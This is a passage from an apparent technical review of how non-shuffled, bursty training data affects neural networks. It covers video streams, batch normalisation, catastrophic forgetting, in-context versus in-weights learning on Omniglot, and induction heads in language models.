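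| Arrangement | Similarity within a batch | Similarity between batches | Score, small network | Score, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 0.171 | 0.738 | 63.5 | 67.8 |
| Shuffled once, then sliding window | 0.171 | 0.999 | 63.9 | 68.8 |
| Original order | 0.665 | 1.000 | 61.3 | 58.2 |

Overlap between batches did no harm, so the drop in scores came from near-copies within each batch. The larger network scored 51.0 without any training on video. Training on video in random order added 16.8 points, while training in the original order added only 7.2 and left the larger network worse than the small one. When Martinović and colleagues repeated the final training on street scenes, scores varied by only about half a point.

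The loss was smaller on other streams. The larger network lost 2.0 points on kitchen video, 2.4 on dashcam video and 3.8 on video of one person's daily life, compared with 9.6 on the London walk.

The effect of natural order also depends on what the network is learning to do. Contrastive learning trains a network to give different outputs for different images. In a nine-minute window, many of those images show the same street, so the network learns to tell apart things it should treat as alike. On ImageNet, a small network trained this way on the ordered walk scored 68.7%, below the 71.9% of a network with no training on video. Masked reconstruction, which treats each frame separately, scored 77.1%.

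Martinović and colleagues' remedy, StreamMAE, makes the near-copies less alike. It varies colours, skips parts of the network at random, and crops different regions of each frame, often choosing those where something has moved. With these changes, the larger network scored 69.0 on the ordered London video, slightly above the 67.8 from random draws. But the run with random draws did not include the changes, which might have improved its score too.

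Han, Gokay and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients*, trained a model by masked reconstruction on 220,000 videos of people handling objects, each a few seconds long, and then trained a small classifier to recognise the actions. Accuracy was 54.9% with shuffled clips, 46.1% when each batch held all four clips from each of 128 videos, and 30.3% when each batch held one clip from each of 512 videos and the next batch held the following clip from the same videos. Han and colleagues attribute the larger drop to similarity between consecutive batches, which Martinović and colleagues found harmless.

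The results may disagree because the worst arrangement also separates the stages of an action. One batch contains only the beginnings of videos and a later one only the ends, whereas every window of the shuffled London frames resembles the whole walk. On another collection of videos, 10-second clips of general human activities, the same two arrangements gave 44.7% and 43.5%, compared with 46.3% for shuffled clips.

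### Gradients that point the same way

With shuffled data, consecutive gradients are nearly unrelated, so their random parts tend to cancel. Carreira et al. and Han et al. both found that with ordered video, consecutive gradients often point in almost the same direction. After 100 equal steps in random directions, the weights are typically about 10 step lengths from where they started, compared with 100 step lengths if every step is in the same direction. In that case, all of the movement fits the weights to the current scene.

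Momentum makes this worse. Many optimisers replace each gradient g with a running average, usually

mₜ = 0.9mₜ₋₁ + 0.1gₜ.

If the gradients are independent and average zero, the running average is typically √(0.1/1.9), or 23%, of the size of a single gradient. If the gradients are all identical, the running average is as large as a single gradient, so each step is more than four times as long as it would be with independent gradients. Carreira and colleagues found that optimisers without momentum did better on ordered video, and that reducing Adam's momentum made up part of the difference.

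Han and colleagues instead remove the repeated part of each gradient. They keep a running average c of past gradients and update the weights with

u = g − ((g·c)/(c·c))c,

which is the part of g at right angles to c. If the cosine of the angle between g and c is 0.9, u is 44% as long as g. If the cosine is 0.99, u is only 14% as long. A scene that hardly changes therefore hardly changes the weights.

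The method recovered only a small part of the loss. Accuracy on the videos of people handling objects rose from 46.1% to 48.0% in one ordered arrangement and from 30.3% to 32.6% in the other. By a simpler measure, the method also improved the results of training on shuffled clips, from 19.0% to 21.0%, so not all of its benefit comes from correcting for order. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) applies the method to reinforcement learning, where an agent's successive experiences are also closely related.

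The London results don't fit this explanation well. When Martinović and colleagues used masked reconstruction on the ordered video, consecutive gradients had a slightly negative similarity. Removing the repeated part of the gradient raised the larger network's score from 58.2 to 60.6 but lowered the small network's from 61.3 to 58.3. Turning off momentum lowered StreamMAE's score from 69.0 to 67.1. Each of their updates used hundreds of frames from several minutes of video, while Carreira and colleagues' network saw one moment at a time. This difference may explain why momentum helped StreamMAE but hurt Carreira and colleagues' network.

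### Recent answers as a shortcut

A network trained on video in order can do well by predicting that whatever was in view a moment ago is still there. Carreira and colleagues varied how often the network updated its weights. A large network updated at every step scored 45.7 on its own stream and 25.1 on new videos. When updated every 16 steps, or about every 2.5 seconds, it scored 30.2 and 28.0. On new videos, the frequently updated networks sometimes labelled objects that were not there, which the researchers attribute to strong expectations about what is currently in the scene.

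Less frequent updates weaken this habit but also make the network slower to adjust to a new room. On the training stream, guessing from the previous answer beat every trained network in the table above, because objects stay in view for many consecutive steps. When the task was to predict 0.64 seconds ahead instead of 0.16, the guess scored 30.7 and the network trained in order scored 32.8.

Photographs uploaded to the internet have the same problem. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) uses about 37 million photos in chronological order. The model predicts where each photo was taken, then learns the answer before moving to the next. Its average accuracy was almost double the best earlier result.

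But *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) reports high accuracy on the same collection from a program that predicts the most common location among the last few photos, without using the images. This presumably works because people take many photos in one place, so the locations are bursty. High accuracy on the next photo is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise places.

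Whether the shortcut is a fault depends on the model's purpose. If a phone's owner is spending a week in Lisbon, "Lisbon" is a sensible first guess for where the next photo was taken. *Test-Time Training on Video Streams* (2023) studies models that keep training on each frame as it arrives. How much they benefit from retaining what they learned from recent frames depends on how similar neighbouring frames are.

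### Statistics of the current scene

In some networks, the output for each image depends on the rest of the batch. Batch normalisation takes each feature the network computes, subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation. During training, it calculates both from the current batch. Once the network is in use, it normally keeps the values from training, but these can be wrong if the new images differ from the training images, for example because it is raining. Many methods for adapting a model in use therefore recalculate them from the latest batch.

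Suppose a feature has the value 5 for cars and 1 for everything else. If a tenth of the images in a batch show cars, the mean is 1.4, and subtracting it leaves 3.6 for each car. If every image shows a car, the mean is 5, and subtracting it leaves 0 for all of them, so normalisation removes the information that identified the cars.

Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, measured the effect using CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and other damage. They showed the images to the same networks either in random order or clustered by class. They also tested networks on a real driving sequence altered to look rainy. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

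| Method | CIFAR-10, random order | CIFAR-10, clustered | Driving sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3 | 42.3 | 12.3 |
| Statistics from the latest batch | 21.6 | 73.4 | 35.4 |
| The same, plus training for confident answers | 18.8 | 76.4 | 39.6 |
| NOTE | 20.1 | 21.1 | 10.9 |

Adaptation cut errors by about half on randomly ordered images, but on clustered images the same methods made the network perform much worse than it did without adaptation. On the driving sequence, they roughly tripled its errors. Larger batches reduced the harm for most methods because they were more likely to contain a mix of classes, but they also delayed the model's predictions.

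NOTE keeps the mean and standard deviation from training unless an image's own values differ from them by more than chance would explain. This step does not use the other images in the batch, so on its own it gave an error rate of 24.6% in either order.

NOTE also adapts the network using a memory of 64 images instead of the latest batch. When the memory is full, a new image from an under-represented class replaces one from the most common class. The true classes are unknown, so the method uses the classes the network predicts. On the driving sequence, NOTE's advantage over no adaptation was smaller than the variation between runs, so it avoided the damage but did not clearly improve the network. On motion-sensor data from people's daily activities, it reduced the error rate from 62.6% to 51.0%.

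*Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (2023) addresses the same failure by starting from the training statistics and updating them slowly, so that a few minutes of motorway traffic change them little.

### Overwriting and replay

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. A batch from one street contains no kitchens, so nothing in it counteracts a change that makes the network worse at recognising them. The all-aeroplane batches from a sorted CIFAR-10 have the same problem with the classes they leave out.

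In an extreme example from Han and colleagues, a network initially classified 74.4% of ImageNet test images correctly by matching each one to similar labelled images. After it trained once, in order, on a video of a walk around Venice that lasted less than two hours, its accuracy was 1.8%. When they removed the repeated part of each gradient, its accuracy was 51.8%. The drop to 1.8% suggests that the network's outputs had become nearly useless for any image, which goes beyond forgetting old material. Han and colleagues report no shuffled run of the same length, so order may not account for the whole loss.

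Overwriting is sometimes less complete. When Martinović and colleagues trained StreamMAE on the London walk followed by one through Budapest, it scored 69.4. When they instead used about 50 hours of walks ending with the same Budapest video, it scored 73.8. The scores would have been about equal if only the latest video had mattered. Some knowledge probably did fade, though, because averaging the weights saved at four points during training raised the score of a network trained on 95 hours from 74.0 to 75.5.

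The most direct remedy is replay, in which the program stores some past examples and mixes them into later training. This makes batches more varied and lets earlier scenes keep contributing to the gradient. Replay also requires extra memory and computation.

Carreira and colleagues tried replay by storing the latest 10,000 examples and training on four at a time, but this improved the overlap score by only 2%. Using 16 at a time did not improve it further. If each example was one four-frame step, the store covered only about the last 27 minutes, which is enough to mix footage from different rooms but not to represent a whole day. Replaying a random sample of the entire stream would better test whether replay prevents forgetting.

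The 64-image memory in NOTE shows how much the choice of stored examples can matter. Even with ordinary batch normalisation, error with this memory was 27.5% on the clustered CIFAR-10 images and 25.8% on the shuffled ones. But NOTE changes only about 0.02% of the network's trainable weights, so it has much less to overwrite than a network learning from scratch.

### Neighbouring frames as a training signal

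When a toddler turns a toy car around, the front and the side look different but appear within a second or two of each other. A network can use this closeness in time to learn, without labels, that both views belong to the same object.

In *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with recordings of 38 toddlers and their caregivers playing with 24 toys for about 15 minutes. Head cameras and eye trackers recorded what each person looked at. The researchers cropped the video to a small area around the point of gaze and trained networks to give similar outputs for crops close together in time. They then trained a simple classifier on those outputs to identify the toys.

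| Centre of the crop | Toys recognised |
|---|---|
| Where the toddler looked | 86.3% |
| The middle of the camera's view | 83.8% |
| A random point in the view | 73.6% |

Random points often jump from one toy to another, so neighbouring crops no longer show the same object. Random points also land on the background more often, which could lower accuracy even if the order made no difference.

The time between paired crops is better evidence. When the network was trained on toddlers' recordings, recognition was best if it matched crops up to 1.5 seconds apart, but with adults' recordings, increasing the gap only made recognition worse. Toddlers looked at toys they were holding for longer than adults did, so a crop taken a second later was more likely to show the same toy from another side. Across individual recordings, recognition was better when looks at the same toy were longer, but it was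 only weakly related to the total time spent looking at toys.

The classifier learned from labelled images of the same 24 toys, although the test images came from different play sessions. The results are therefore about recognising familiar toys from new views and don't show that the network could learn new kinds of object more easily.

This use of time is compatible with shuffling. A program can use the original order to pair each frame with one close to it in time, then shuffle the pairs so that every batch contains many different objects and no single scene dominates an update.

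### Clusters, near-copies and drift

Shuffling the London walk breaks up the clusters in which a bus or a shopfront appears. It also separates near-identical frames and mixes the beginning of the walk with the end. None of these video experiments measured the gaps between an object's appearances, so the fall in scores does not isolate the effect of burstiness.

Near-copies appear to explain much of it. When Martinović and colleagues took 15 frames a second from the London video instead of 3.75, StreamMAE's score fell from 69.0 to 65.2, even though the network received more training. But at the higher rate, a window with the same number of frames covers a quarter of the time, so it also contains fewer scenes. Training on the same 12 hours of video four times gave a score of 71.7, compared with 73.8 for about 50 hours of different walks.

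The CIFAR-10 streams come closer to isolating the effect of clustering, because both orders contain the same images and a run of frogs shows many different frogs. Clustering still raised the error rate from 21.6% to 73.4% when normalisation used the latest batch, but the rate stayed at 42.3% when the network processed each image separately with fixed weights. Clustering can therefore do harm without near-copies, but only if something in the system combines neighbouring images or carries information from one to the next. These networks had already been trained on shuffled images, so the result is only weak evidence about learning from scratch.

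*Temporal Regularized Learning* (2026) describes a suitable design for that. It arranges handwritten digits in runs of 16 different images of the same digit and trains a network to give neighbouring images similar outputs. This training uses the labels only to order the images, and the paper compares the result with training on a shuffled version of the stream. For video, researchers could cut the London walk into one-minute pieces and shuffle them, which would remove the slow drift while keeping the near-copies.

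## Character images shown in clustered and unclustered sequences

In video, clustering occurs together with near-copies and slow drift. Chan and colleagues varied clustering on its own in the experiments behind their contrast between natural data and i.i.d. training sets. They used images of handwritten characters, but they wanted to explain in-context learning in large language models. For example, a model given three invented words with their meanings can often use them correctly straight away, although its weights haven't changed. In-weights learning, by contrast, stores information in the weights through gradual training, which is how a model learns the capital of France.

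Most language models are transformers, networks that can compare each element of their input directly with all the earlier ones. Chan and colleagues asked whether this design alone can produce in-context learning or whether the training data must also have certain properties, such as burstiness.

### Eight labelled drawings and a query

The Omniglot dataset contains 1,623 characters from many alphabets, and 20 people drew each character. In the standard experiment, the network trains on 1,600 of the characters. Each input has eight drawings, each followed by its label (a number), and then a ninth drawing, called the query, whose label the network has to predict. Every character keeps the same label throughout training.

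In a bursty sequence, three of the eight labelled drawings show the query's character. Three others show a second character, so the network can't succeed by giving the most common label. In the remaining sequences, all the drawings show characters chosen at random from 1,600, so only about one sequence in 200 (8/1,600) contains a labelled drawing of the query's character.

All characters are equally common overall, whatever the share of bursty sequences. Changing that share therefore changes the clustering but not the marginal distribution.

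A network can label the query character in a bursty sequence in two ways. It can use a label learned in training, or it can find an earlier drawing of the same character in the sequence and copy the label that follows. Copying works even for characters that were not in the training data, but a random sequence almost never contains an earlier drawing of the query character.

Bursty sequences also give the network far more practice at finding a match earlier in the sequence than at remembering any one character's label. Suppose 90% of the sequences are bursty. In 1,600 sequences, each character is the query about once, so the network practises recalling that character's label about once. It practises finding a match about 1,440 times, because the procedure is the same for every character. If all the sequences were random, it would practise finding a match about eight times.

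### Separate tests for context and weights

The in-context test uses characters left out of training. Each sequence has eight labelled drawings, four of one new character and four of another. The test randomly labels one character 0 and the other 1 for each sequence, and the query shows one of the two. Chan and colleagues compared only the network's scores for 0 and 1, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. These labels belonged to other characters during training, so the network also has to override those learned associations.

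The in-weights test uses characters from training with their usual labels, but none of the labelled drawings in the sequence shows the query's character. Any of the 1,600 labels could be correct, so guessing is right about 0.06% of the time. This score is not directly comparable with the in-context score, because a network that scores 60% in context is only a little better than guessing, while one that scores 60% on the in-weights test has learned most of the characters.

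Chan and colleagues found these effects:

| Change in the training data | In-context learning | In-weights learning |
|---|---|---|
| More bursty sequences | Better | Worse |
| More characters, from 100 to 1,600 | Better | Worse |
| More labels per character | Better | Not reported |
| More variation among drawings of a character | Better | Worse |
| More skewed character frequencies | Worse | Mostly better for common characters |

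The benefit of bursty sequences has held up well. *Is attention required for ICL?* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2023) repeated the test with 13 network designs and 1,512 training runs. None of the designs learned in context when every sequence was random. When half the sequences were bursty, two designs showed a strong preference for context, and when 90% were bursty, four more learned to use it consistently.

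### Making memorisation harder

The next three changes in the table all make memorisation harder. With more characters, each one is the query less often. This only partly explains the difficulty, because the network trained on 1,600 characters learned their labels more slowly even after the same number of exposures to each. Rotating and flipping the drawings produced 12,800 characters, which improved in-context learning further. Because some characters look the same after being rotated or flipped, this also gave some images several labels.

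Giving characters several labels on purpose had a similar effect. Each sequence used one randomly chosen label per character throughout. If a character has four equally common labels, a model that has memorized all of them will still pick the right one only a quarter of the time, while copying the label from a matching image in the sequence is always right.

The researchers were surprised that in-context learning was weaker when each character had only one drawing than when it had 20. Variation in the drawings makes both in-context learning and memorisation harder, but it hindered memorisation more.

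In-context learning may not need a large number of classes, although Chan and colleagues concluded that it needs both that and burstiness. In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) trained networks on only 200 characters and at first found no in-context learning. It became strong when they gave the query's character a random label in 20% of sequences, changing the label of any matching drawings as well. A large number of classes seems to be one of several ways to make memorisation unreliable.

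### Common and rare characters

Large language models are good at both learning from context and memorising their training data. In most of their experiments, Chan and colleagues could not get one network to do both, but they succeeded when some characters were much more common than others. They used 12,800 characters and 90% bursty sequences, and made the frequency of the r-th most common character proportional to r^(−α). With α = 0, where all characters are equally common, the network learned only from context. With α = 1, it learned from context and also memorised the ten most common characters. At higher α, it no longer learned from context.

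The frequencies help explain this. With α = 1, the ten most common characters make up about 29% of draws, so memorising them is worthwhile, but context remains useful for the many rare characters. With α = 2, those ten make up 94% of draws, so using context adds little once a network has memorised them.

Random sequences drawn from the same skewed distribution also contain matches for the query by chance, on average 0.13 at α = 1 and 3.2 at α = 2. At α = 2, a random sequence therefore has about as many matches as a bursty one. In-context learning disappears there anyway, so repetition in the input isn't enough to produce it if memorisation is easy.

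The combination at α = 1 was incomplete. The network never memorised the rare characters. Its in-context accuracy was also relatively low when the researchers considered its scores for all possible labels instead of just 0 and 1, because it often preferred labels that weren't in the input.

Training on a mixture of tasks can also teach a network to use both memory and context, without skewed frequencies. In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) trained a small network on some sequences that it could solve only from memory and others, made from entirely new classes, that it could solve only from context. The network learned to solve both kinds.

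### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads its input one element at a time and keeps a running summary, so it can't go back to an earlier drawing. Chan and colleagues trained two types of recurrent network on data in which 90% of the sequences were bursty. None of the 60 runs did better than guessing on the in-context test. The transformers were also at least as good at in-weights learning, so the recurrent networks didn't fail the in-context test simply because they had memorised more.

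Lee and colleagues later tried three types of recurrent network, and the best runs of each learned in context with both 90% and 100% bursty sequences. The average run still failed, and they attribute the successes to lucky settings. Recurrent networks can therefore learn in context from such data, but far less reliably than transformers.

### Why the ability appears suddenly

Reddy reproduced the main effects with a much smaller transformer, using random points instead of drawings. The network had two attention layers, which set how much weight each earlier element gets, followed by a classifier. For the network to find a match, the first layer has to connect each label with the item before it, and the second has to find the label connected to an item like the query. Together, these steps form an induction head, a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item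 and copies what followed it.

In Reddy's experiments, accuracy first rises slowly and then jumps. During the slow phase, the network learns only that the answer is one of the labels in the input. With 32 possible labels and eight in the input, picking one of the eight at random raises accuracy from 3% to 12.5%.

A simplified equation shows how this leads to a jump. With these numbers, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

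loss = log(1 + 7e^(−z) + 24e^(−z′)),

z = c(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 16) and z′ = c·e^y/(e^y + 16).

Here c measures how strongly the classifier turns a label it receives into a prediction of that label, and y measures how strongly the query attends to the correct label. The 7 stands for the wrong labels in the input and the 24 for the labels that aren't in it. In turn,

y = a·e^b/(e^b + 8),

where b measures how strongly each label attends to the item before it, and a how strongly the query responds to a match.

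The quantities a, b and c all start at zero. While c is zero, changing a or b alone has no effect on the loss. Raising c lowers the loss from log 32 towards log 8, because it rules out the 24 absent labels. Once c is large enough, better matching also lowers the loss, so a and b grow quickly and accuracy jumps.

The equation implies that the slow phase is useful. If all possible labels appear in every input, there are no absent labels to rule out, and raising c brings no initial benefit. When Reddy tested this in a simplified network, it learned to find matches in only two of six runs and converged to a worse solution in the other four.

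Reddy chose by hand which quantities to keep. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, derived a similar reduction for a broad class of tasks that require finding and copying information. They proved that if a transformer's weights start within a certain small family of settings, they stay in it throughout training. A handful of numbers then describes the whole network, and the researchers used them to prove that the data's statistics govern the competition between in-context and in-weights learning. In experiments, they also observed weights that started elsewhere moving towards this family, but they did not prove that this happens.

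### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues found that some networks relied on context at first and then shifted towards memory. This is unsurprising when 90% of sequences are bursty, because a network cannot solve the other 10% from context. Reddy's network always ended up memorising when some sequences were random and none used new classes.

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh and colleagues (2023) found the same shift when every sequence was bursty and the model could solve all of them by looking back. Chan and colleagues had stopped training after 500,000 steps, before in-context accuracy peaked, while Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million. In-context accuracy rose and then fell, even though the training loss kept improving.

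More characters and moderately skewed frequencies delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Penalising large weights stopped the decline throughout the experiments, but the network then learned little or nothing in its weights. The ability also faded when the researchers replaced the drawings with word representations from a language model, though these networks still labelled single items and did not read text.

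The decline in these experiments means that Chan and colleagues measured an intermediate stage of training. Even the combination of both abilities at α = 1 may depend on stopping training at the right time.

Reddy's network did not lose its in-context learning, and Reddy suggested that larger networks might lose theirs by slowly memorising a limited set of training images. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the ability also faded in a two-layer network trained with only two labelled drawings per sequence (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*).

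In this smaller experiment, instead of learning in context, the network learned which label belongs to each character, but it used this knowledge only to choose between the labels in its input. When the correct label was present but beside the wrong drawing, it reached 98.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the correct label was missing, it did barely better than guessing.

The usual in-weights test leaves the correct label out of the context, so it can miss most of what such a network has stored. When every training sequence is bursty, the test sequences also have a form that never appeared in training. Part of the trade-off that Chan and colleagues measured may therefore reflect how the network uses stored information rather than how much it stores.

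The two strategies also help each other. In 2025, Singh and colleagues found that both use nearly the same second layer, while the first layer changes as one strategy replaces the other. When the researchers reassigned the labels in every sequence, so that only looking back could work, the network learned much more slowly. It learned quickly if they gave it the second layer of a network that had already switched to stored labels. For this network, these results contradict Reddy's proposal that the two kinds of learning might proceed independently at different speeds.

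### Identical drawings

In-context learning may eventually give way to memorization because two people's drawings of a character never match exactly, while the character's stored label is always the same. In-context learning lasted when the 2025 experiment made the matching drawing identical to the query. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network with eight labelled drawings.

An identical match within a sequence makes looking back easier, while the 20 drawings across the dataset keep memorisation hard. When Chan and colleagues used one drawing per character, they made both matching and memorising easier, so this result only seems to contradict the earlier finding that variation helps in-context learning.

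Bratulić and colleagues found that identical matches matter even more with photographs. Networks trained on bursty sequences of everyday objects or textures did not learn in context until the sequences included exact copies of the query. Learning in context was harder still with brain recordings of people imagining movements. On three new sets of recordings, accuracy was 33% to 34% with bursty training alone, about the same as the 33% expected from guessing. With exact copies and some random labels, accuracy was 38%, 40% and 48%.

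The researchers attribute the failures to the difficulty of matching complex images. Easy memorisation could also be part of the reason, because the photographs came from few categories, such as 80 in one collection, and the researchers' networks had also failed with 200 handwritten characters.

Bratulić and colleagues also found that one exact copy among the eight Omniglot drawings was enough, and concluded that burstiness is not essential. But a random sequence contains only 0.005 matches on average, so one guaranteed match is 200 times the average. Their result shows that three matches are unnecessary, though the query's character still has to recur soon after it last appeared far more often than it would by chance.

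### Depth and separate representations

The number of layers has no consistent effect on the balance between in-context and in-weights learning. Singh and colleagues (2023) found no clear trend, but *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 layers gave better in-context learning and worse in-weights learning than four.

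In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite using only bursty sequences. They trained one network that started with four layers and grew to 12 by copying them, and another that applied the same four layers three times. Both kept more in-context learning than an ordinary 12-layer network but learned less in their weights. The grown network performed much like an ordinary four-layer one. In-context learning still declined gradually, as in the earlier experiments.

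When Kapl and colleagues reassigned the labels in every sequence, all the networks reached almost 100% accuracy, though the ordinary 12-layer network took longer. All of them can therefore look back through the sequence, so the differences in the main experiment concern which strategy each network adopts.

To find the source of the trade-off, Chen and colleagues examined how transformers represent the query. In networks that relied on memory, representations were grouped by character, regardless of the labels in the context. In networks that relied on context, a character's representation shifted with its label in the input, but different characters were harder to tell apart. Using a larger image-processing network, which represented single drawings in more detail, almost eliminated in-context learning.

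They then built a network that processes the labelled examples and the query separately and combines the results only at the end. It did well on both tests across the range of training data they tried, including data on which an ordinary transformer did well on only one. The data alone therefore do not force the trade-off seen in standard transformers.

### Similar examples in place of repeated characters

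Unlike characters, which either match or don't, sentences can be more or less alike. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) further trained language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation and other tasks. They placed up to five solved examples before each new one and varied how similar those examples were to it.

Models trained with random examples gradually lost their ability to use context. When a very similar example was available, they did worse than models trained without any examples. Models trained with only similar examples kept using context, but they learned less in their weights and were more likely to copy an irrelevant answer. Training worked best with a mixture in which some inputs had only random examples, some had only similar ones, and some had one similar example among random ones.

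This is close to the trade-off Chan and colleagues found with bursty and random sequences. But these models could already learn from context, so the experiment shows which data preserve that ability, not which create it.

### What "bursty" means in these experiments

Chan and colleagues call a sequence bursty if certain characters recur within its nine drawings. They did not measure inter-event times. Reddy uses B for the number of times a class appears in an input, which is unrelated to the burstiness parameter B.

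The standard parameter can still be estimated by joining the training sequences into one long stream. A bursty sequence contains four different characters if the two remaining drawings show two further characters, while a random sequence nearly always contains nine, one for each drawing. If 90% of sequences are bursty, a sequence contains an average of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 4.5 characters, or two drawings per character. About half the gaps between drawings of the same character are therefore very short, and the other half span many sequences.

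If the long gaps are roughly exponentially distributed and make up a share q of all gaps, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is √(2/q − 1). With q = 0.5, this ratio is 1.73, so B is about 0.27, which is between the values for "also" and "theory" in the talk.origins archive.

This value of B is a poor guide to whether the network can learn from context. Suppose the four drawings of a character in one bursty sequence were spread over four consecutive sequences, one in each. The short gaps would grow from a few drawings to about nine, still far below the average gap of 1,600, so B would hardly change. But no sequence would contain a match, and the network could not use earlier sequences because it processes each one separately.

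The sequences are sampled independently of one another, so the drawings depart from i.i.d. sampling only within each sequence. The clusters also end with the sequence and rarely contain more than four drawings of a character. Unlike the clusters of "theory" in talk.origins, they do not tend to occur near one another.

Clustering also helps here only because the query belongs to one of the clusters. If a sequence showed two characters three times each and the query were a third character, the labelled drawings would be just as clustered, but they would not help the model label the query.

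## Repeated word pairs in the training text of language models

Chan and colleagues put the matching drawings into their sequences on purpose. Language models train on ordinary documents, where words recur only because their writers repeated them. The model learns to predict each token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it, so every position is a query.

### From documents to context windows

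*Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes how training text is usually prepared. A program joins randomly chosen documents end to end, with a marker between them, until they fill a context window, the span of input that the model can use when it makes a prediction. The program cuts the last document short if it doesn't fit.

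As with the news archive, picking whole documents at random leaves the word clusters within each one intact. But it scatters articles about the same event across the training run, so successive training steps use nearly unrelated text, unlike successive steps on video in its natural order.

Most windows also contain unrelated documents. Zhao and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens and varied which documents shared a window. Grouping similar documents raised accuracy on classification tasks with examples in the input by 11.6% relative to random grouping. This gain is more likely to have come from less distraction by unrelated text than from extra practice at using earlier text when words recur between documents. Models that could attend only to the current document did about as well as those trained on grouped documents with windows of 2,048 tokens,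 and better with windows of 8,192.

### How an induction head completes a name

The induction heads in Reddy's small transformer matched a query to a labelled item. In text, the same mechanism completes repeated phrases, such as "the Dursleys" in the Harry Potter books. Suppose "Dursley" is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When the name first appears, a head in an early attention layer links "urs" to the "D" before it. When "D" appears again, an induction head in a later layer attends to "urs" and raises its predicted probability. The heads then raise the probability of "ley" in the same way, even if the name never appeared in the training data.

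Repeated token pairs are common. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, counted them in 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile, a collection of text that includes web pages, books and code. At 31.7% of positions, the current token and the one before it had already occurred as a pair in the same window.

### Web text with more and fewer repeats

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested how repeated word pairs affect induction heads. Most of their models had two layers and 50 million parameters, and each trained for one pass through a billion tokens of English web text from the CC100 dataset. To detect induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence of tokens, repeated once. A head's score is the average share of its attention that goes to the token after the current token's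 earlier occurrence, so a perfect induction head scores 1.

The researchers cut the text into short chunks and selected among them to set the share with at least one repeated word pair, because deleting the repeated pairs would have broken the grammar. They used chunks of 64 tokens because natural chunks of 1,024 tokens almost always contain a repeat.

With more repetition, the score rose more steeply and ended higher. The correlation between repetition and the point at which the score began to rise was −0.64, which was not significant (p = 0.12), but there may be a real effect that so few runs could not establish. Chunks without repeats may also differ from others in subject or style.

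Batch size and window length had clear effects on timing. If B is the number of windows in a batch and C the number of tokens in a window, induction heads begin to form after about

U = e^13.26/(B^0.37 C^0.62)

updates of the weights. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23%, and doubling the window length reduces it by 35%. But each update then uses twice as many tokens, so the total number of tokens needed rises by 55% and 30%. For 16 windows of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens.

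Aoyama and colleagues fitted this formula to 35 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, including six that others had trained on the Pile. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. No induction heads formed with windows of 16 tokens or fewer.

### How often a token returns and what follows it

The share of chunks with a repeated pair is a crude measure, so Aoyama and colleagues defined two others. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the window. *Reliability* is the share of those repeated tokens whose next token also followed an earlier occurrence. In "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", three of the nine words are repeats (the second and third "the" and the second "cat"), so frequency is 33%. Of those three, only the third "the" is followed by a word that followed it earlier ("cat"), so reliability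 is also 33%.

They then generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of CC100, in windows of 64 tokens. The first half of each window had no repeats, and the second half had a chosen frequency and reliability. They trained 60 models on different combinations. Induction heads formed when reliability was above roughly

0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

This requires a reliability of about 16% at a frequency of 90%, and about 37% at a frequency of 10%. Reliability matters more than frequency. A frequency of 10% with a reliability of 90% produces as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 90% with a reliability of 10%, but only the first combination led to induction heads.

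These measures separate the repetition of a word from the repetition of the word that follows it. In the Omniglot experiments the two changed together, because a repeated character always appeared with its label. In text, a word can be bursty without being useful to an induction head. For example, if "theory" occurs ten times in a passage and is followed by a different word each time, copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence will always give the wrong prediction.

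Frequency does not measure burstiness, because it includes repeats due to chance. A token that makes up 5% of a text would occur about three times in an average 64-token window even if the text were shuffled.

### Natural text and the boundary

Aoyama and colleagues also measured four large collections of training text. The table gives frequency first and reliability second.

| Collection | 16-token windows | 64-token windows | 1,024-token windows |
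|---|---|---|---|
| CC100 | 5%, 2% | 17%, 7% | 46%, 14% |
| FineWeb | 6%, 3% | 21%, 16% | 53%, 29% |
| Dolma | 6%, 3% | 22%, 14% | 55%, 30% |
| The Pile | 17%, 17% | 34%, 35% | 67%, 54% |

According to the formula, 64-token windows of CC100 would need a reliability of about 30% for induction heads to form. Their reliability is only 7%, yet models trained on them still formed induction heads. The artificial windows had repeats only in their second half, which explains part of the mismatch, but correcting for this would still leave the required reliability well above 7%.

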